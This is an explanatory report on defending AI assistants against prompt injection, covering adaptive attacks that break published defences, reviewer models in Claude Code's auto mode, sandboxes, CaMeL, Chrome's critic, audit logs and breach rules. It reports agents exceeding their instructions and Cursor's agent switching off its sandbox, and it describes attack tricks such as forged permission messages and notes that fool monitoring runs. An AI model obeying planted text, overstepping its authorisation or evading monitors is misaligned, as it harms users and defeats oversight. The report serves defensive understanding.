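Providers usually add defences beyond the model itself. They also screen what the model reads, ask the user to approve risky actions, and block some actions regardless of the model's output. Defences that rely on a model to recognise an attack barely disrupt the user's work, but a patient attacker can keep rewording the text until one of them fails. Fixed limits are harder to bypass this way, but they remove features that people wanted when they connected the assistant to their accounts.

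### Training and detection

Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train Claude to resist planted instructions. This method rewards a model for good behaviour so that it behaves that way more often. In training, Claude reads simulated web pages that contain planted instructions and earns a reward when it recognises them and refuses to comply.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar process for the Atlas browser agent. An attacking model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a record of what the agent would do, including the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. The attacking model then revises the injection and tries again. In one attack it found, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI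 trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that work.

Anthropic also runs classifiers on all untrusted content that enters the model's input. They look for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons, and adjust Claude's behaviour when they find any. The safeguards in Anthropic's Chrome extension initially reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 by 0.4 percentage points, and by 6.6 points after Anthropic improved them.

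Those figures come from Anthropic's own automated attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

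In one method, a program wrote candidate attacks, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the best ones to write the next batch. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the program succeeded in 69%, while every scenario was beaten by at least one participant.

Spotlighting, one of the defences, adds markers that help the model tell trusted text from outside text. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. For Meta SecAlign, a Llama model trained to ignore instructions in outside data, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96% with the adaptive attack.

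Classifiers did little better. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's commercial Model Armor, and 71% of the time against a fourth. Many of the successful attacks were worded like routine office instructions. One claimed that company policy required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file.

A defence called MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the model attempts the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the outside text, not the user. Attackers who knew this added a note telling any system summarising the text to ignore the instructions. The malicious action then appeared only in the first run, and the attack succeeded 95% of the time.

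These results don't give a failure rate for current products. The researchers were testing whether a defence could be broken, not what resources that would take, so they allowed themselves a lot of computing power and, when attacking classifiers, could see each attempt's suspicion score. Another team's work supports their conclusion. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed eight defences more than half the time.

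Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers. Most of the planted instructions that Google found on public web pages were crude, so classifiers may stop many of the attacks that assistants encounter today. Classifiers also block some legitimate text by mistake, and making them stricter would block more.

Training can have side effects too. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 and its SecAlign version as email assistants. When the user had asked only for a summary, ordinary Llama replied to about half of the emails that invited a reply, and SecAlign replied to more than 85%. In another test, neither model followed any of the planted instructions, but Llama reported 90% of them to the user and SecAlign only 55%. Both results concern one older model, and newer training may avoid the problem.

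### Approval prompts and the people who answer them

A user who answers an approval prompt may know something the model can't, such as whether her builder really has a new bank account. But this only helps if she reads the prompt, and coding agents can produce hundreds of them a day.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. However, users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they examine a plan more closely than a single command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

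Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to measure how carefully people read prompts. The testers did coding work with Claude, and at some point a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. But that doesn't explain why the testers' attention fell during the session.

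Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Auto mode lets Claude read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer, which decides whether the user authorised them. The reviewer receives the user's messages and Claude's commands, but not Claude's explanations or anything the tools returned. Instructions planted in an email therefore can't reach it directly, nor can Claude argue for an action it has been deceived into taking. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the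 user.

In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorise Claude to overwrite the project's history. The tools' output is also hidden from the reviewer, so if Claude tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't check whether Claude looked up the job's number or invented it.

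Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information, such as whether code is about to go to a public or private place. In tests with the safety firm Apollo Research, the reviewer's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did.

Auto mode's best result is weak evidence that its reviewer stops injections. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and with auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. But the average success rate was only 0.09% with auto mode off, so there were almost no successful attacks left for the reviewer to stop. The attacks had also been tuned to an older model, Opus 4.7. The test shows a clearer benefit from automatic review for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the success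 rate was 19.0% with full access and 5.8% with Codex's automatic review.

In an outside test reported in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode did much worse, missing 81% of the risky actions in 128 scenarios. Many of the missed actions were file edits, which the product is designed to let through without review. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the 81% rate doesn't apply to ordinary work, but file edits skip review there too.

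Anthropic's evidence supports auto mode for people who would otherwise click "approve" without reading. The company still recommends that people review important changes to live systems.

### Sandboxes and lists of allowed sites

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits whatever led the model to run a program, so the protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack. A coding agent that can write only to its project folder can't delete photographs the user keeps elsewhere, even if an attacker controls every word it reads.

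Sandboxes are quite inconvenient. According to Anthropic's engineers, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Users then tend to open gaps in the sandbox. It can also have a gap from the start, as ChatGPT's container did when directory lookups carried data out of it. An agent may also be able to switch the sandbox off, as Cursor's did.

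A list of allowed sites gives attackers fewer ways to get data out. Developers who give OpenAI's Codex internet access can restrict it to certain domains and kinds of request. The list fails if a permitted site forwards data elsewhere, as Microsoft Teams did in EchoLeak. It also fails if the assistant can post data somewhere the attacker can read it on a permitted site, such as in a public code repository.

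### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode applies fixed limits to ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI introduced it in February 2026 for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and began extending it to personal and small business accounts on 4 June. The company designed it for people who are more likely to face a determined attacker, such as executives and security staff, and says most users don't need it.

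| Feature that Lockdown Mode limits or turns off | What the user loses |
|---|---|
| Live web access | Current pages; ChatGPT reads stored copies instead |
| Images in answers | Pictures alongside the text |
| Deep research, including shopping research | Long reports compiled from many sources |
| Agent mode | An agent that clicks through websites for her |
| Network access in Canvas, the editor for documents and code | Programs that fetch or send data |
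| Live connectors | Up-to-date answers from mail, calendars and files |
| File downloads | Files downloaded through ChatGPT |

Most of these features can send requests to outside servers, and several published attacks on ChatGPT used such requests to steal data. With stored pages, the request never leaves OpenAI's network. The software enforces this even if the model has accepted the attacker's instructions.

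Planted text in a stored page can still distort ChatGPT's answers. Administrators of company accounts can also keep chosen apps and actions enabled, because some work depends on them. If these include an app that can read mail and an action that can send it, attackers again have a way to get data out.

Limits on outside requests also don't stop a leak within OpenAI's own systems, like the one between two ChatGPT accounts that Check Point described in September 2026. Turning off live connectors would reduce what such a leak could expose.

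Lockdown Mode is most limiting for people who bought ChatGPT to work in their accounts. A lawyer who uses it to discuss documents may hardly notice the change, but someone who relies on it to manage her calendar would no longer have a reason to connect it.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, is designed to keep more of the assistant's usefulness. A model writes the plan before the system opens any mail, so outside text can't choose the assistant's actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's parts, which would work as follows if a user asked, "Send Anna the draft contract. Her new address is in her last email."

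1. A planning model reads the request and a description of the available tools, but no mail. It writes a short program that finds Anna's last email, extracts an address, opens the contract and sends it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It attaches labels to the email's text that record where it came from and who may read it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns only an address.
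4. The interpreter stores the address with a label showing that it came from the email. The planning model doesn't get a chance to read it and change the plan.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the labels on the contract and the address against a security policy, which allows or denies the action.

If an attacker has planted a line in the email asking the assistant to forward all password resets, nothing is forwarded, because the program contains no step for this. The attacker can still trick the second model into returning the attacker's address instead of Anna's. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows, for a similar mail task, that an address taken from an untrusted email is still marked as untrusted when the program tries to use it. A policy can then block the program from sending a private contract to that address.

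The same policy would also block the address if it really were Anna's. The user would then have to confirm it, or the organisation would have to loosen the policy. CaMeL therefore still requires judgement, but only about one address, which is easier to check than everything an email might cause an agent to do.

The security results from AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks, are encouraging. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later test with both fixed and newly generated attacks, reports attack success rates below 7% for CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT. Without a defence, one kind of attack succeeded 50% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

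Usefulness varied much more. Without an attack, assistants using one of these two defences completed 26% to 67% of their tasks, depending on the model and the defence. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63% without any defence.

Part of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write code for handling a tool's answer before it has seen one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that developers had to add an exact description of each tool's output to get reasonable results. They need to do this only once per tool, but ordinary agents can work out the format themselves. CaMeL is also slow, which *ToolFence* (2026) attributes to writing the program, correcting it after errors and calling the second model.

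*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that CaMeL's guarantees depend on a trustworthy user request and correct policies, and that data can still leak through side channels or combinations of permitted steps. For instance, one step might copy a private figure into a shared document and another might send that document to a customer, though each could be acceptable on its own. CaMeL also can't guarantee that a summary is true, because the second model may repeat false statements from the text it reads.

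### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule that needs no special interpreter. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three in the same session, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check.

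The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft but covers more, because its third property includes any change the agent can make, so an agent that can delete files but can't send anything out also has this property.

Meta applies the rule to a mail assistant in three ways. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders. It could run in a test environment without real data. Or it could read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. Only in the last case is the assistant still useful to most people, and its safety depends on the list of recipients or on someone reading the drafts. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

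Meta's rule is defined by session, which makes it harder to apply to an assistant with memory. If the assistant reads a stranger's email on Monday and saves a note from it, that note is still untrustworthy input when a new session loads it on Tuesday, and a designer who counts only Tuesday's emails would miss it.

Meta offers the rule as guidance for developers, and its examples are hypothetical designs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre passes on a shorter rule, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email could not open the user's files. David C credits the rule to a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

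### Google's design for Chrome

Google uses part of the thinking behind CaMeL in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how the browser checks the actions its Gemini agent proposes. The model that plans the next step has to read web pages, so an attacker can influence it. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. The critic sees a description of the action but not the page's raw content, so instructions on a web page can't reach it directly.

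Chrome also limits the agent to websites that are relevant to the task. An agent asked to put a recipe's ingredients into a shopping basket, for example, has no reason to open the user's mail. In the full design, the agent may only read some sites and may click or type on others. To reach a new site, a hijacked agent would need approval from a component that doesn't read web content either. Google began with a simpler version that keeps one list of sites where the agent may both read and act.

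Another check restricts the web addresses the model writes to known public ones, to keep it from adding private data to an address. The agent must also ask the user before opening certain banking and medical sites or signing in with a stored password, and the model never sees the password. The protection for purchases and messages is weaker. Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before them.

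These limits work best when an attack takes the agent away from its task. Suppose a user asks for a good, cheap T-shirt, and a seller plants text in a product review that steers the agent to his own shirt. The agent is still on the right site and shopping for a T-shirt, so the critic would probably approve. Chrome also scans each page for injections, but this scan has the same uncertainty as other classifiers. Parker does not give success rates for the finished system.

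### Is a complete repair possible?

Most of these defences try to separate instructions from data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that this can't be enough, because some attacks contain no instruction that looks out of place. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and state that the head of department has approved it. The assistant should act on the request only if the approval is real. A defence that makes the assistant ignore such statements will also make it ignore genuine approvals.

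Their formal argument compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the approval for a payment is genuine, and in the other, an attacker has invented it. If the agent can't check the approval, it must pay with the same probability, p, in both. It then wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − p and pays the attacker with probability p. These error rates add up to 1, so making the agent more cautious reduces payments to attackers only by increasing refusals of genuine requests.

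The proof doesn't show that every assistant will face such a pair, since a digital signature, a call to the department or a question to the user could distinguish the two situations. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, but argue that attackers can invent an unlimited variety of claims, while each method of checking covers only some of them. They expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

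They also tested an email assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the user had not authorised to send anything. An attacking model had access to the assistant's standing instructions and could revise its email up to 15 times in each of three separate tries. It got the assistant to send a message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common trick was to include a forged earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission.

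Emails written for that assistant also worked unchanged on others, succeeding 63% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 93% against Gemini 3 Pro. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection classifier, did about as well as random guessing at distinguishing emails with false claims of authority from neutral ones.

The experiment is strong evidence that these models trusted text they should have checked. It is weaker evidence that the problem cannot be fixed, because a mail program can look in the user's Sent folder to see whether she wrote the message. Clear limits also helped in a separate test, where emails combined a request the user had authorised with one she had not. GPT-5.4 carried out the unauthorised request in 34% of cases, but never when the user had stated that outside messages needed her approval.

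OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. It compared the problem to online scams and wrote that the nature of the attack makes firm guarantees difficult. But the company expects to reduce the harm by finding attacks before criminals do and making them more expensive to carry out.

David C doubts that a complete fix is possible, because a language model can't separate commands from data as a database can. He fears that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection with AI, but without a complete fix at the end. SQL injection dates from the 1990s but peaked around 2010, after developers had added SQL databases to many websites without protecting them. It took years of breaches before safer methods became the default.

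Attack success rates have fallen quickly, which is the best reply to the pessimists. The number of scenarios that attackers broke in Anthropic's browser test fell by more than 80% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, even without added safeguards. Anthropic aims for agents that can do valuable work "without significant prompt injection risk", which doesn't require a success rate of zero. People use email despite fraud, and they may be able to accept a similar risk with AI assistants.

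The formal argument concerns claims that nobody can check, but most tests use actions that are clearly wrong, so falling attack success rates don't refute it. The argument also doesn't establish how often an ordinary user will meet such a claim. In practice, the important disagreement is about how much harm a rare successful attack could do. A 1% chance of a misleading restaurant recommendation is tolerable, but the same chance of sending a company's payroll to a stranger is not. David C concludes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

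## What should an organisation settle before it connects an assistant?

A customer organisation decides what an assistant can reach if it follows planted instructions, though it has little influence on how often that happens. It also decides which tools staff may add and what records it will have when something goes wrong. These decisions are easiest to make before anyone connects a mailbox, because employees soon rely on whatever the assistant can do.

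### Permissions and identities

Assistants often have permissions they don't need for their work. The *AI Security Incident Tracker*, published by the security vendor PointGuard AI, lists a demonstration from October 2026 in which a researcher hid instructions in a public GitHub repository. ChatGPT followed them and added a workflow, a script that GitHub runs automatically, to a private repository that the user had connected. The researcher obtained a test secret this way without the user's approval. OpenAI closed the report as out of scope. ChatGPT could not have added the workflow if it had only had permission to read the private repository.

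Some services, such as ChatGPT's Gmail connection, don't offer such narrow permissions. An administrator can switch off sending in ChatGPT, which helps against a planted email but not against a stolen token.

Short-lived tokens limit the damage from token theft. The thieves who stole Drift's tokens used them for at least ten days. A token that expires after an hour is much less useful to a thief, but many services also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that software exchanges for new access tokens. A thief who takes both can keep getting access. The organisation should therefore ask how long the refresh token lasts, whether it works from any computer and who can revoke it. With shorter lifetimes, employees have to sign in more often, and scheduled tasks may stop until they do.

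An agent should preferably have its own account. The connected service can then distinguish the agent's requests from the employee's, and an administrator can disable the agent without locking her out. The agent also doesn't inherit all the access she has collected over the years. But someone has to give it access to each folder it needs, and if every department grants too much, the agent may end up with more access than any employee. An agent that serves many people must also check who is asking, or staff could use it to read files they can't open themselves.

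### Files that too many people can open

When a workplace assistant can search everything an employee can open, old folders that were shared too widely become easy to find. Those folders also give an attacker more to steal. An attacker using EchoLeak could have stolen a file shared with the whole organisation by targeting any employee.

To fix this, administrators can list the folders that are open to the whole company or to anyone with a link, and ask each folder's owner who needs access. Checking everything could take months, so it makes sense to start with folders that contain pay, health, legal disputes, customer data or stored passwords, and to keep the assistant out of them until that work is done. Some employees will lose access they were using, and someone will have to handle their requests to restore it.

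An organisation should tighten permissions on shared files before it connects an assistant, rather than rely on the assistant to skip files labelled confidential. The file store can then refuse access even if the assistant's filter fails. Copilot failed to apply such a filter in early 2026, although tighter permissions would not have prevented that fault because it involved employees' own sent mail and drafts.

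### A list of approved tools

An organisation that approves connectors, MCP servers and skills should record each one's publisher, its exact address or version, and what it may do. Recording only the name is not enough, because an attacker can redirect a connection without changing the names of the tools. The Hacker News (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious npm package changed the MCP server addresses in a user's Claude Code settings. Claude Code then connected through the attacker, who could capture access tokens for other services. Administrators should therefore keep the approved addresses in settings that neither the developer nor the agent can edit.

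A tool can also change after the organisation approves it. The Hacker News mentions a skill for the AI agent OpenClaw that looked harmless when users installed it but let an attacker influence the agent later. Locking the version and reviewing each update would limit this risk but also delay security fixes.

An audit of 3,984 skills from two marketplaces found that 534 (13.4%) had at least one critical problem, such as malware, prompt injection or exposed secrets. ESET's figures suggested that only about one skill in 300 was malicious. The two figures are compatible because the audit also counted dangerous mistakes by honest developers. Reputable publishers also make mistakes, such as the sign-in flaws Salt Labs found at three services, so someone in the organisation should receive each publisher's security notices.

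### What administrators can see

Microsoft logs Copilot use automatically for customers with auditing switched on. According to Microsoft, a record shows who used Copilot, when and in which app, and which files or emails it opened, with their sensitivity labels. It also shows whether a policy blocked access and whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in a particular item. The standard fields identify messages by number but don't include their text. An investigator could therefore see that Copilot had opened a payroll file, but would need another source to find out what the employee had asked.

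The injection flag marks only the attacks that Microsoft detects. EchoLeak's email evaded Microsoft's classifier, so a log might have shown it as an ordinary message. Microsoft can also log the use of other companies' assistants, but it charges by the record and keeps each record for 180 days.

OpenAI provides ChatGPT compliance logs only to Enterprise and Edu customers. The logs cover conversations and the use of connected apps and, since December 2025, administrators' changes, sign-ins and Codex use. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* states that OpenAI keeps the logs for 30 days, so a customer that wants them for longer has to download them continuously. Thirty days is short, given that OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal almost 12 weeks before the Australian government heard about it. If a customer heard about a problem in its own workspace that late, OpenAI would no longer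 have the logs.

Buying a monitoring product may not solve this, because the product may not receive the conversation logs. OpenAI introduced a new system for these logs in March 2026 and removed the old one in June. Its documentation names more than a dozen monitoring partners but lists only Relativity as supporting the new logs. A firm that uses another partner should check whether that partner still receives the logs.

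Anthropic's records for Claude used to have a larger gap. MintMCP, which promotes its own kind of monitoring, quotes earlier Anthropic guidance against using Cowork for regulated work, because Anthropic's audit systems did not capture it. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces that Enterprise customers can now retrieve prompts, answers and tool activity from both products. The feature is in beta and does not cover Claude Code on the web or sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

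Other Claude records contain less. Organisation owners can export an audit log covering the past 180 days, but it gives only identifiers for chats, not their titles or content. According to Anthropic's Chinese-language FAQ, *Compliance API 常见问题*, the Compliance API doesn't expose prompts or answers from programs that use an API key either. A firm that builds its own assistant on Claude therefore has to log the conversations itself.

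When the work runs on the provider's servers, the customer can't use its own network equipment to check whether the logs are complete. Cowork sessions that start on the web or a phone, for example, run in Anthropic's cloud. A connected service such as Google or Salesforce may keep its own record of each request, which would allow a partial check. But that record would not include a request to an attacker's website, as in ShadowLeak.

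Logs can also be wrong. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training firm Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording that it had opened it. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that this could happen by chance and that a user could cause it deliberately. Datadog later found that the log omitted some changes to agents in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, although Microsoft's documentation listed those changes as recorded. Before relying on a log, an administrator should open some test files through the assistant, change a few settings and check that the log records every action.

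### What "zero retention" covers

Zero retention usually means that the provider does not store prompts or answers after it responds. Customers should ask about exceptions, such as storage for abuse checks or under a court order. Chat history and memory can't work without storage, so an organisation that wants zero retention may have to give them up.

The promise also binds only the company that makes it. In HD Moore's experiment, systems at MiniMax opened links from many requests labelled zero-retention. Connected services, the makers of MCP servers and any company that runs the model for the provider may handle the same text under different terms.

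Good logs help investigators, but they are also another copy of what employees typed. Anthropic hosts the Cowork and Claude Code transcripts that customers retrieve, and if a customer passes them to a monitoring company, one more supplier holds them. One compromise is to keep the record of actions for a year and the text of conversations for a much shorter time. After the text is deleted, investigators could still see which files the assistant had opened, but might not be able to tell why.

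Deletion isn't immediate either. When a customer deletes an item through OpenAI's compliance system, OpenAI may keep it internally for up to 30 days.

### Repairs without a notice

Customers may never learn about a flaw that a provider has repaired on its own servers. Cloud companies used to say nothing about such flaws. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft promised to issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services, even when customers did not need to take any action.

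Under the CVE programme's rules, a company should assign a CVE number to a flaw if it could cause significant harm or if anyone outside the company needs to act or assess the risk. Microsoft applied a narrower test to the gap in Copilot's log. It rated the flaw "important", one step below critical, and did not give it a number. It fixed the flaw in August 2025 and told Korman it had no plans to inform customers.

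Korman accepts that this was consistent with Microsoft's policy but thinks the policy is wrong, and in this case he has the better argument. The fix did not restore the missing log entries, so a hospital that uses the log to show who opened patient files would need to know that it could be incomplete for the months before the fix. Korman also learned that Michael Bargury of Zenity had told Microsoft about the problem a year earlier. heise's *AI assistant* also reports that Microsoft knew of the fault for months and did not inform those affected.

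OpenAI's narrower policy assigns CVE IDs to flaws in software that it distributes, which customers may have to update, but the company "will generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues" (OpenAI, 2025). ChatGPT runs mostly on OpenAI's servers, so the company's public list of CVEs is a poor guide to how many flaws ChatGPT has had. Anthropic has been able to assign CVE IDs for its own software and services only since 28 July 2026 (Callahan, *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*).

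Researchers' reports are often the best source. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, for instance, describes a flaw in ChatGPT and the changes OpenAI made to fix it. But researchers can describe a fix only if the provider explains it or they test the product again.

### Permiso's report to OpenAI

In spring 2026, the security firm Permiso found that ChatGPT could display an attacker's links and images in its own answers. The attacker added instructions to a web page, and when a user asked ChatGPT to summarise the page, the summary ended with a fake security alert about her account. The alert could contain a link or a QR code to the attacker's site. A QR code is harder to check because the user opens it on her phone, where the filters on her work computer don't apply. Loading an image also gave the attacker the user's IP address and browser details.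 The attack did not take data from connected accounts, but a user who believed the alert might have given away her password.

Permiso's *ChatGPhish* includes a timeline of the firm's dealings with OpenAI. Permiso reported the flaw on 29 April, and OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce the attack from the details provided. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May. OpenAI's reporting programme first classified it as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. The last entry before Permiso published its findings on 29 May is a request on 7 May for further discussion of the flaw's impact.

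OpenAI answered well within the three business days in which it aims to acknowledge reports. However, its policy sets no deadline for repairs, and Permiso's timeline doesn't mention a repair. The duplicate classification means someone else had already reported the problem, so OpenAI had known about it for longer than the timeline covers. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* concluded that OpenAI had apparently not fixed the flaw, but inferred this from the same timeline.

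Customers had no public way to learn about the attack during those four weeks. After 29 May they could warn staff not to trust account alerts inside a summary, but they still couldn't tell whether the attack worked. Only OpenAI could have told them when the flaw was fixed and whether anyone had exploited it.

### What to ask for in a contract

A 500-person firm probably can't change OpenAI's or Microsoft's standard terms, but it can ask each provider the same questions, choose the plan with the better terms and leave a feature switched off if the answers are poor. Smaller suppliers may be more willing to negotiate.

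The notice period should begin when the supplier suspects a breach, because investigations can take weeks. A three-day deadline for the first warning would have helped OpenAI after the Mixpanel theft and Notion's customers after the Fireworks break-in. Early warnings will sometimes be wrong, as Fireworks' first one was, but they let the customer cut the connection while the supplier investigates. The contract should also name a person to contact, since OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare portal to an address for public tips.

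Customers also need notice of serious flaws that the provider has already repaired. A useful notice gives the dates when the flaw was open, the data it exposed, and whether the provider has searched its logs for signs that anyone exploited it. With that information, the firms affected by the gap in Copilot's log could have marked the affected months of their logs as unreliable.

The provider should list every supplier that handles the customer's text, along with what each one receives and which features use it. Without that last detail, Notion's customers could not have known that a usage statistics feature sent their conversations to Fireworks. If the provider gives notice before it adds a supplier, the customer has time to object or switch off the feature.

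VentureBeat advises security managers to ask for attack success rates for each way of using the model, such as browsing or coding. A single score can mislead, as Mythos 5's uneven results showed. The customer should also ask how many attempts the attacker had, which safeguards were on, and whether the tests covered the model it will get. VentureBeat recommends an independent test before staff start using the agent, and 30 days of checking the vendor's claims before expanding the agent's use.

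### A worked example

Suppose a wholesaler with 500 employees and 40,000 customers plans to give its 80 sales staff an assistant connected to the company's mail, shared files and customer database.

| Connection | Permission | Worst plausible outcome | Control | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read messages and write drafts | A planted email makes the assistant leak a confidential offer or put a false bank account in a summary | Employees send every message themselves; the assistant can't open web pages or load outside images | No automatic replies, and no looking up a new customer's website |
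| Shared files | Read the sales and product folders | A document from outside makes the assistant leak the prices agreed with other customers | The firm repairs the folders' permissions first and connects no others | Staff have to search finance and personnel files themselves |
| Customer database | Read single records through the agent's own account | A thief with a stolen token copies the whole customer list | Short-lived tokens, no access to bank details, and a limit of 2,000 records a day | No reports on all customers, and staff have to update records by hand |

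The daily limit of 2,000 records leaves room for normal work. If each salesperson looks up 20 customers a day, the assistant needs 1,600 records. A thief with a working token could copy at most 2,000 on the first day, or 5% of the list. In ten days, the time the Drift thieves had, he could still copy half the list, so the database should also alert someone when the assistant reaches the limit. Sales staff would probably raise the alarm too, because they could no longer look up their customers. The database itself has to enforce the limit, since a thief who uses the token directly bypasses the assistant's settings.

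The table treats each connection separately, but the greatest risk comes from combining them. A stranger could send an email that makes the assistant look up another customer's orders and include them in a draft reply. The salesperson might send the draft without reading to the end. Using one agent for mail and another for the database would prevent this, but staff would have to copy order details into their replies, which is the work they most wanted to avoid.

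A less disruptive option is to let the assistant retrieve only the record of the customer who sent the email. The mail program checks the sender's address, and the database returns only the matching record, whatever the message says. This applies the National Cyber Security Centre's rule of giving the model no more privileges than the sender. An attacker who takes over a customer's mailbox could still see that customer's orders, but not the other 39,999 records.

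## What do laws and standards require?

A contract between a provider and its customer can settle who pays for a leak, but it doesn't release either of them from duties to regulators or to the people whose data leaked. In the European Union (EU), an organisation whose assistant leaks personal data usually has 72 hours to report it. In the United States, the duty to tell people depends mostly on where they live and what kind of data leaked. The EU's most direct rules on resisting attacks such as prompt injection don't apply until December 2027.

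### Leaks of personal data in the EU

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A company that gives its staff Microsoft 365 Copilot is normally the controller of its customers' data, with Microsoft as its processor. But when a private person connects her own mailbox to ChatGPT, the GDPR doesn't cover what she does for purely personal purposes. OpenAI's privacy policy names the company's Irish subsidiary as the controller for such users in the EU.

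Article 32 of the GDPR, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Security of processing*, requires both controllers and processors to take security measures that suit the risk, given the state of the art and the cost. The article mentions encryption and the ability to keep data confidential, but nothing specific to AI. After a leak through an AI assistant, a regulator would have to decide which permissions, approval prompts and filters were appropriate for it.

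Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a controller must tell the regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk (GDPR.eu, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*). A processor must tell the controller "without undue delay". Because that is not a fixed deadline, customers often ask for a number of hours in the contract.

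If the risk to people is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell them too. According to Eduverse's *Security of processing and breach notification*, the controller doesn't have to contact people if it has since removed the high risk. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, it must make a public announcement instead. The regulator can order a controller to tell people if it hasn't done so.

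EU regulators may soon receive fewer reports of data leaks. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed on changes to EU data rules. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that controllers would have 96 hours to report a breach and would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk. If an assistant sent a stranger a list of names and work addresses, the controller might not have to report it. The changes are not yet law, and the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* notes that negotiations will begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

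### The AI Act

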